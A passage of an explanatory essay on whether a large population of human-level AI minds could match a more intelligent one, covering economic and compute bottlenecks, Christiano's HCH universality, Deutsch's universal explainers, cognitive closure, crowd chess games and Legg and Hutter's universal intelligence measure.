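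Jones (2026) applies the same idea to computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones's explanation is that a computer can invert a matrix, a routine calculation on a table of numbers, very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

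The size of the effect depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution described earlier. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. If s is the share of the economy made up of tasks that suddenly become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

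(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by less than a fifth. But the formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, which means the people who used to do the automated work do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the workers and machines already doing them, output would rise by nearly 80%. The results are also very sensitive to σ, as the bottom row of the table shows.

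Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time, with each new idea making it easier to automate more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can be infinite, so the model must break down before that date, but it shows how much growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

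For this forecast, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". From the answers, they calculated that machines have been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

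*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation could come earlier than he assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The disagreement is therefore more about how long weak links will last than whether they exist.

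A population of human-equivalent minds would remove some of these bottlenecks at once. Choosing a matrix to invert or a hypothesis to test is cognitive work, which such a mind could do by definition. Jones's comparison with computers is strong evidence that fast calculation is worth little without judgement, but much weaker evidence about machines that have judgement. Other tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, would remain bottlenecks at least until there were good robots.

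### When AI research runs short of experiments

AI research may have its own bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly on existing hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the laboratories responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, well above 1, which means that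 thinking and computing are good substitutes.

They then measured computing by how many experiments it could pay for at nearly the size of the largest models. Computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If a calculation costs a tenth as much and the largest model needs a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

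The two estimates lead to very different forecasts. Suppose researchers and experiments count equally in Whitfill and Wu's formula, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. At a σ of 2.58, its research effort would rise about 330-fold, before any loss from duplicated work. At a σ of 0.5, its effort could not more than double, however many researchers it added, and at a σ of zero it would not rise at all.

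Neither estimate is reliable, because both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. To divide computing between research and training, Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

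The most important unknown is how much AI laboratories can learn from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size gives the same result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. This would be a one-off gain, but if researchers kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller models, the limit on the number of tests would keep rising. Better thinking would then make up for scarce experiments, much as better predictions of which drugs will fail would make up for scarce trials.

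Experiments also take time. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson note that training each new generation of AI could take months. If a training run takes three months, a laboratory can train at most four generations in a year, however many researchers it has. It could shorten the runs by training smaller models or finding more efficient methods, and Eth and Davidson think such workarounds may be good enough.

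### Learning from inside a data centre

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that minds confined to a data centre might improve only at tasks that a computer can score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he denies that this would quickly produce minds superhuman at everything else, because he thinks AI becomes good at what it can practise.

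Programming is unusually easy to practise. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is the finished work itself, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasively about the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

A better learner would need less data, but Reed argues that this doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. For example, he is fairly confident that no AI company has much data on which of several possible drone designs would help Ukraine most.

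To rely on simulation instead of real-world trials, an AI would need to know whether success in the simulation meant success in reality. Reed notes that even in programming, maintainers of real software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. He adds that an AI can't simulate the preferences of millions of customers in advance, because people reveal them only by choosing.

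Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and ASI, including several related problems. One is the "data wall", where models are growing faster than the supply of new text they can usefully learn from. Models trained carelessly on their own output stop improving or get worse. A system can avoid this by using extra computing power to improve its first answer, then learning from the better one. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, worked this way, but it could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. General intelligence has no comparable score, which Genewein and colleagues list as a separate bottleneck. They suggest that AI could help build better tests.

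Another of their bottlenecks is an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observations. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian knowledge in it, and think it highly improbable that it could work out general relativity. But the model might fail because it lacks the necessary observations, not because it can't form new concepts. A brilliant person with only the same books would probably fail too. If new concepts do have to come from contact with the world, some progress will go only as fast as experiments, since the AI would have to test each concept against reality.

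The strongest reply to Reed is that AI companies do not work in isolation. Millions of people already use their models, and each use can show where a model fails. The AI minds Amodei describes can also run laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. Reed's argument is therefore stronger as a limit on how much a population could learn quickly and in secret than on what it could eventually learn. He partly agrees, because he thinks superintelligence is possible and expects it to come through widespread use.

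A human-equivalent mind should also be able to learn an unfamiliar job as a person does, by starting badly and improving. Reed doubts that AI researchers could perfect this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. There is some evidence that artificial problems can help. Genewein and colleagues cite a DeepMind agent that trained on a vast set of computer-generated tasks and became a generalist within that set. The tasks had simple rules, however, so it is unclear how far the result applies to running a company.

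### A century in a decade, or a normal technology

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. The number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year, but once AI systems could do the same work, research effort would grow as fast as chip supply and software efficiency.

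Given the returns to researchers described earlier, making progress ten times faster takes 100 times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, and 10,000 times as many if λ is 0.25. Suppose AI systems together matched all human researchers, and their number then grew tenfold a year, the rate at which Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow. After four years, they would match 10,000 times as many researchers. So a shortage of researchers would not rule out a century of progress in a decade, even with steeply diminishing returns.

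By Amdahl's law, though, delays that nobody can shorten or run in parallel must account for no more than a tenth of the century. The advances that MacAskill and Moorhouse list from 1925 to 2025 depended on the outside world to very different degrees. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, needed little beyond thought. The discovery of DNA's structure depended on X-ray images, and modern cosmology on telescopes. More thinkers might have designed better instruments sooner, but someone would still have had to build them.

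In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption goes only as fast as people, companies and institutions can change. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came around forty years later, after owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

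The best reply is that new companies do not have to wait for old ones to change. AI workers arrive already trained, and copies of them could run a business designed around AI from the start. Reed also suggests that AI companies may enter one industry after another themselves, though his reason is that they may have no other way to get the data their models need. But a new hospital would still need a licence and patients who trusted it, so this reply is more convincing for online services than for medicine.

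Discovery can also outpace adoption. A population of AI minds might make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade while most people's lives changed more slowly. In that case, both pairs would be partly right. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also slows discovery, because inventors often learn what to improve from seeing their products in use. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, have needed years of driving on real roads, and have had to expand slowly because mistakes can kill people.

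The other bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues list could affect either forecast. Research may get harder, but AI makes it much easier to add researchers in response. An operator could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Money, energy and other resources may not keep up with demand, and today's neural networks may be the wrong basis for AGI. More research could ease both problems.

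Governments might also slow AI down after an accident or a public backlash, and more research alone would not reverse that decision. Genewein and colleagues think competition between companies or countries could still override it. They don't claim to know which of the seven bottlenecks would stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

### From mathematics to politics

Fields differ greatly in how long researchers have to wait to find out whether an idea is right:

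| Field | What tests an idea | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Minutes to days |
| Software | Automatic tests, then real users | Seconds for tests, weeks or more for users |
| AI research | Training runs | Hours to months |
| Laboratory biology | Experiments on cells and animals | Days to months |
| Medicine | Trials in people | Years, sometimes decades |
| Particle physics | Accelerator data | Decades, if physicists need a new machine |
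| Economic policy and politics | What people do after a change | Years, often with no clear answer |

Extra minds should help most at the top of the table, where they can test their own work almost immediately, though a quick test may not cover everything that matters. Near the bottom, a larger population can still choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but it must wait longer for each result.

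A problem can move up the table when someone replaces an experiment with a calculation. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can often work out in minutes what used to take months or years of laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Simulating a whole patient well enough to replace a clinical trial would presumably need far more data, much of which nobody has collected.

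Political ideas are hard to test because a government can't try two policies on the same country in the same year and compare the results, and people may change their behaviour once they know what the government plans. Amodei is less confident about economics than about biology, and doubts that an AI could plan an entire economy. He still thinks good decisions matter. Several East Asian countries grew at about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after their planners made a few important decisions well, and public health campaigns eradicated smallpox. He is least hopeful about conflict, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because opposing sides can both use it.

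## Can many human-level minds do everything a more intelligent mind could?

A brilliant scientist has to wait as long as a very able one for a clinical trial to finish, but may notice something in the results that the other would miss. A large population of human-level minds might reach the same idea later, or never. The online essay *Are human brains universal* roughly defines a universal mind as one that can eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent can learn. This definition allows unlimited time, which a population with a deadline doesn't have.

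### A clerk with a pencil

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing analysed computation by imagining a person who works on squared paper, follows fixed rules and looks at only a few symbols at a time. With enough paper and time, this person can calculate anything that a computer can. If a superintelligent AI is a computer program, the person could therefore carry out each of its steps by hand and reach the same answers, and a million people could share the work.

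The philosopher John Searle used a similar clerk in his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. According to a guess in an essay from the Foresight Institute, such a man would work about a quadrillion times too slowly. He would need about 32 million years to do one second of the program's normal thinking. A better program would help only up to a point, because unlimited improvements in speed would eventually let a man shuffling cards hold a conversation in real time.

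DeepSeek V4 Pro, a present-day model, needs about 98 billion operations for each token. A clerk who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need 31,000 years to produce one token. If the model in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run needed as many operations per token, one agent's 13 million tokens would take the clerk 400 billion years, or about 29 times the age of the universe. Eight billion clerks could do it in about 50 years if they divided the work perfectly, but they couldn't, because many operations need the results of earlier ones.

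AI minds could run a more intelligent mind's program on a computer instead of working through it by hand, but they would first need the program. If they ran it, the more intelligent mind would be doing the thinking, and the population would have shown only that it could operate a machine. alanf, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replies that if people learn to write such programs, they will be able to simulate them, and if nobody learns to, the programs won't exist. But developers already train AI models without understanding how they work, and a population might likewise produce a more intelligent mind whose thoughts none of its members could follow.

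### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, makes the stronger claim that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he divides the argument into two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

A brain, like a computer, can run any program it has the memory and time for. Deutsch concludes that brains can be inferior to other thinking machines only in speed and memory, and that people can increase both. If someone builds a device that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

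The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The interview *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. One objection is that another species might have special hardware for concepts that we can't form. Deutsch answers in the interview that any part of a brain affects the rest only by sending signals and changing the levels of chemicals. An artificial device that produced the same effects could do the same job, so a person born without the part needed for love or mathematical insight could have it added.

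Deutsch guesses that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, since its smaller memory would probably be enough. If so, ape brains have had enough capacity for physics all along, yet no ape has discovered any. On this view, hardware alone doesn't let a mind find new explanations. Deutsch's conclusion therefore depends on whether the software people already have can always find the next explanation, and the fact that brains can run any program doesn't establish that it can.

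Deutsch's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and doubted that they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch put their difficulties down to software in nearly every case. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch replied that adults might treat both twins alike because of a trait nobody has measured. Even if Deutsch is right about what everyone could learn, learning a theory from a teacher is easier than discovering it.

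They also disagreed about whether creativity comes in degrees. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors open. If a cat can be creative within limits, people may have limits too. Deutsch thinks the cat is running a sophisticated program from its genes. In his view, that program can deal with unfamiliar surroundings but can't tell a story or form an explanation. Deutsch's view is coherent, but we have no test that could distinguish unlimited creativity from creativity whose limits we haven't reached.

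The LessWrong version of *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the objection that calculating something is different from understanding it. With an infinite notebook and unlimited time, a person could work out an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still not understand the result. Understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to use it in new ways. This is a good objection to the clerk argument, because a million clerks might produce a correct theorem that none of them could build on. It is less damaging to Deutsch, who treats being able to explain anything as an additional ability to being able to compute anything.

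### Christiano's threshold

In *Towards formalizing universality*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. One arrangement he considers, called HCH, is an idealised civilisation of human-level minds organised as a tree. A person with a question to answer can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can pass still smaller questions to further copies, and so on.

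Christiano's definition compares a team's beliefs with those of any simpler program. The team "dominates" the program if, for every quantity X,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E₁ is the team's estimates, E₂ is the program's, and E is the expectations of whoever is comparing them. Φ is some information about both sets of estimates. If the team puts the chance of rain at 30% and the program puts it at 60%, the person comparing them should still expect 30%, because the team has already taken account of everything useful in the program's forecast. No fixed team could do this for every program, so Christiano lets the team grow with the program, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than it. A way of organising people is universal if it can produce a team that meets this condition for any program.

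The team can easily understand a program that makes good predictions by drawing short chains of deductions from a few axioms. They can follow the deductions and learn from the program's success that the axioms are probably true. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to understand. The simulation may contain everything there is to know about two people talking in the room, but the team has to work out which atoms make up a person.

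Christiano's hardest example is a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to mathematical rules. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but nothing identifies which fact. An argument for why the method works might be much longer than the method and much harder to find, and some successful methods may have no such argument. The team would have to decide from the program's record alone what the rows mean and whether to trust them. Christiano's hope therefore depends on teams being able to interpret any method that works, even one no person would have invented. He thinks this is plausible, but methods that "just work" worry him much more than programs that design better programs by reasoning.

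Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a harder case to Christiano in a critique that includes Christiano's replies. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, are bright enough to learn algebra in a day, and stop working forever after that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. He argued that no worker would have time to understand the problem. Together they might carry out the steps of a program that understood it, which he compared to training an immortal dog to operate a computer. He wasn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

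Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and proposed settling it by experiment. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would partly avoid the difficulty. Yudkowsky's example is therefore a weaker objection to a population whose members can spend a year learning calculus. But it applies fairly well to today's agents, which have limited contexts and must leave notes for the next agent.

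### Problems cut into small pieces

Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up thinking, tried a modest version of the experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, some valid and some not. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Participants exposed some of the invalid arguments by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

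In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers split up a longer task, summarising a book. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until only one summary was left. People could judge each stage without reading the whole book. The final summaries were usually sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. A detail that seems minor in its own chapter may be essential to the ending, and someone who has read only that chapter can't know whether to keep it.

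*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports success on a far longer chain of steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs must be moved from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Fresh agents voted on each move, seeing only the current position and a few instructions, and the system finished without a mistake. But the instructions included the method for solving the puzzle, so the agents were like Turing's clerk, who can follow a procedure of any length once someone has provided it. The experiments with film reviews and books had no such procedure, and the divided work was much less reliable.

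### No number of chimpanzees

The case for quality superintelligence relies heavily on comparisons with other animals. Chimpanzees are clever and live in groups, but a billion of them would never do physics. Similarly, adding more people might not make up for what each person lacks compared with a more intelligent mind.

However, chimpanzees may be limited by more than their individual brains. They have no language in which to record what they learn, so a larger population of them doesn't accumulate much more knowledge. Even people achieved little during their long prehistory, until their knowledge began to build up. A species may cross the threshold to accumulating knowledge only once. After that, each generation can start from what the last one knew, and no later increase in intelligence would make as much difference as the first.

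The comparison still has some force. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them more than a hundred signs, but none learned to read a textbook. The chimpanzees had access to human culture but couldn't absorb much of it, so part of the difference must lie in the individual mind. The comparison is therefore good evidence that some minds have limits that adding more such minds can't overcome, though it doesn't show whether human minds have limits of this kind.

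AI may already provide a small example of understanding that people lack. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI systems could work directly with representations of subjects that people don't naturally understand, and says AlphaFold has an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any person's. But the paper also says that automating current human abilities, at much larger scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve. And biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions without sharing its intuition.

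### Cognitive closure

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that there are things human minds can never understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. He argued that people are closed to whatever property links the brain to consciousness. In his view, we observe experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and neither can lead us to the concept that connects the two.

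Jerry Fodor argued more generally in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind with a particular structure will be better at forming some ideas than others, and that there may be true ideas it can't form at all. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. His example is a rat, which can learn to run many kinds of maze but can't learn one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. People are also animals with evolved brains, so it would be surprising if they had no limits of this kind.

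Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis replied in *The End of Science?* (2020) that people who argue this way confuse being unable to imagine something with being unable to describe it accurately. Nobody can picture a particle that has no definite position, but physicists have an extremely accurate theory of such particles and use it to design electronics. Believers in closure also tend to consider a brain on its own, whereas scientists use mathematics, instruments and computers, and work with one another. Scientists can combine these aids in endless ways, so Boudry, Vlerick and Edis ask believers in closure to show that no combination would help with the mystery in question.

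Like a rat, a person can't tell at a glance whether 7,919 is prime, but a person can work it out with a pencil. The rat can't use a pencil or ask anyone who knows arithmetic. A population of AI minds would have every tool that people have, and would probably invent more.

Still, an endless list can leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out every odd one. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis have shown that nobody has proved any subject closed to human minds. But a proof would have to rule out every combination of tools, which is almost impossible, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that no subjects are closed. Some people argue that we couldn't even conceive of a problem that was permanently beyond us. *Are human brains universal* is sceptical of this, because ordinary language seems able to describe any problem, including ones we can't solve.

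### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

Chess provides a direct comparison between a crowd and one exceptional mind. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join, with the crowd voting on each of its moves. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, did the same on Chess.com. Both played White.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
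|---|---|---|
| Crowd | More than 50,000 people | About 143,000 people |
| Form of chess | Standard | Freestyle, with the back-row pieces shuffled at the start |
| Time for each move | One day for each side | One day for each side |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in six and a half weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

Nearly all the voters were far weaker than Kasparov and Carlsen, and a player of their average ability would have lost quickly. Yet Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into a game, and Carlsen couldn't win. In Kasparov's game, in 1999, four young experts published recommendations, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with players on the voters' forum. Strong players analysed the positions in depth, and thousands of weaker players mostly had to recognise whose advice to follow.

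This makes it hard to tell what the crowd contributed. A handful of experts working together for a day on each move might have done as well without the other 50,000 people. Many players also used chess programs, although those of 1999 were much weaker than today's. Kasparov had the advantage of being able to read the crowd's public discussions. Towards the end, one of Krush's recommendations arrived too late for the vote, and there were accusations of ballot-stuffing.

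Chess.com's rules for the 2025 game banned chess programs, but nobody could monitor all 143,000 participants. The starting pieces were shuffled, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Carlsen said the crowd had played soundly but not always ambitiously, as one might expect from a vote. Sound play can be enough in chess because a careful player can often draw against a better one. Caution would help a crowd less if it had to invent something new.

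The two games show that an organised group can play far above the level of its typical member. But two games are a small sample, the groups included some very good players, and their opponents were human. The games are therefore weak evidence about how a crowd would do against a mind as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above the average voter.

### Is intelligence already collective?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that comparing brains leaves out most of what makes people capable. A human brain placed in an octopus's body would probably not survive long, because a person's abilities depend on having a human body, an upbringing among people, and a civilisation's language, books and tools. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no individual brain could. A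 single AI would likewise be competing with billions of brains and everything they had accumulated.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that one better mind, starting with nothing, would quickly overtake everyone, but it doesn't show that all minds can use shared knowledge equally well. A better mind could read the same books and use the same tools as everyone else, and it might get more out of them, as people get more out of a library than chimpanzees do.

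In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take Chollet's theme further, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and thinking together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was, in their words, "functionally more intelligent than he was". Yudkowsky's one-day workers, who help to solve a problem that none of them understands, are in much the same position.

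They find the same pattern inside single AI models. An earlier study by members of the same group examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning often resembled a debate, in which the model questioned and corrected itself from different points of view. Strengthening this conversational style made the models more accurate on hard problems, which suggests that the debate contributes to their accuracy. The habit grew when developers rewarded models only for correct answers, even though nobody had trained them to reason this way.

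Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to split into copies, give each copy a different part of a problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start a smaller society of its own. They point out that social scientists have studied team size, hierarchy and conflict for a century, but AI developers have used almost none of this work.

Their evidence supports the view that groups can do what no member can. It is less useful for comparing many minds with one better mind, because a single model that debates with itself has some of the benefits of a group. If arguing between several points of view solves the problem, the argument can take place in one very capable mind or among a thousand ordinary ones. The thousand have an advantage only if they bring points of view that the single mind can't produce.

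### When diversity beats ability

In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed to have shown mathematically that variety can matter more than skill. They simulated agents searching for high values on a circle of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the list 3, 7, 10 would look three places ahead and move there if the value was higher, then try seven places, then ten, and continue until none of its steps led to a higher value.

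There are 1,320 such lists. Hong and Page formed one group from the ten agents that did best alone and another from ten agents chosen at random. Within each group, one agent carried on where another had stopped. The random group reached an average value of about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the top performers. The top performers had similar lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group of randomly chosen agents will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individual agents. Two of the conditions are that no single agent always finds the best answer, and that for any answer short of the best, some agent in the pool can find an improvement.

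The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes a pool so large that it contains many copies of each kind of agent, so the group of "best individuals" consists entirely of copies of one agent. These copies all get stuck at the same point, while the random group includes an agent that can make progress wherever another gets stuck. Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial once its assumptions are clear, and that it doesn't support claims about hiring or university admissions. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues later found that top performers did better than random groups on less random landscapes, where a method that works in one place is likely to work in another. Most real fields of expertise are probably more like these landscapes.

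Thompson's criticism makes the theorem less relevant to human teams, because companies don't hire a thousand identical people, but more relevant to AI. An operator can easily run a thousand copies of one model, and the copies tend to share the same errors.

The theorem also can't show that a diverse population would match a better mind, because it assumes that somebody in the pool can always improve on the current answer. This means the pool has no shared blind spot, but human-equivalent minds would share one if they have limits. Diversity among them can help with any problem that at least one of them can advance, but only with those problems.

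### What a deadline changes

Suppose a theory requires 100 new ideas, each of which builds on the one before. A better mind finds one a day and finishes in 100 days. A population of human-equivalent minds, however large, takes a month to find each idea and finishes in about eight years. The two are equally capable if there is no deadline, but only the better mind can finish within a year, unless the population can run about 30 times faster and so also finish in 100 days. When a better mind is faster by a fixed factor, running the population faster can make up the whole difference.

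Speed helps much less if a more intelligent mind's advantage grows with the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a problem requires a series of choices between two options, and nobody can tell whether a choice was right until the end. The more intelligent mind sees the right option each time. Human-level minds have to try every combination, and each attempt takes a day at human speed. A million copies running at 100 times human speed can make 100 million attempts a day, enough to solve a problem with 26 choices in a day. With 40 choices they would need up to 30 years, and with 50 they would need up to 31,000 years.

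But if the copies can test each choice as they make it, 50 choices take at most 100 attempts. Much therefore depends on whether a problem offers partial results that someone can check. Mathematicians can often prove a smaller theorem first, and programmers can test one part of a program before writing the next. In such fields, a large and fast population may do nearly everything a better mind could by the same date. It would fall furthest behind on problems where it takes years to tell a wrong start from a right one.

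No amount of time would help with an idea that nobody in the population could form, or a correct answer that nobody could recognise. Chimpanzees show that an intelligent species can have such gaps. Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that people are free of them, but McGinn, Fodor and Chomsky haven't proved that any particular subject is permanently beyond people who have computers and one another's help. A more intelligent mind therefore seems more likely to find answers before a civilisation of human-level minds does than to find answers the civilisation never could, although we can't rule out the second possibility.

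## Is there a highest possible level of intelligence?

There may be a highest possible level of intelligence, or a more intelligent mind may always be possible. To settle this, we need a definition of intelligence that gives every possible mind a score. The best-known one comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who both later contributed to the 2026 paper by Genewein and colleagues. *Universal Intelligence*, their 2007 paper, informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, including a program, an animal or a person.

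### A score for every possible mind

As a formula, the definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. It contains both a problem and a goal, so a chess environment might give a reward for winning.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
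- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

The total, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), always lies between 0 and 1.

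The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58. Even so, the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that recorded which actions had brought rewards would score higher, since it would do slightly better than chance almost everywhere.

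### The agent with the top score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, weighted as in the formula. After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments that predicted something else. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

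No agent can score higher than AIXI, because the score is the expected reward under the same weights AIXI uses. Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations for AIXI, so the upper bound is built into the definition.

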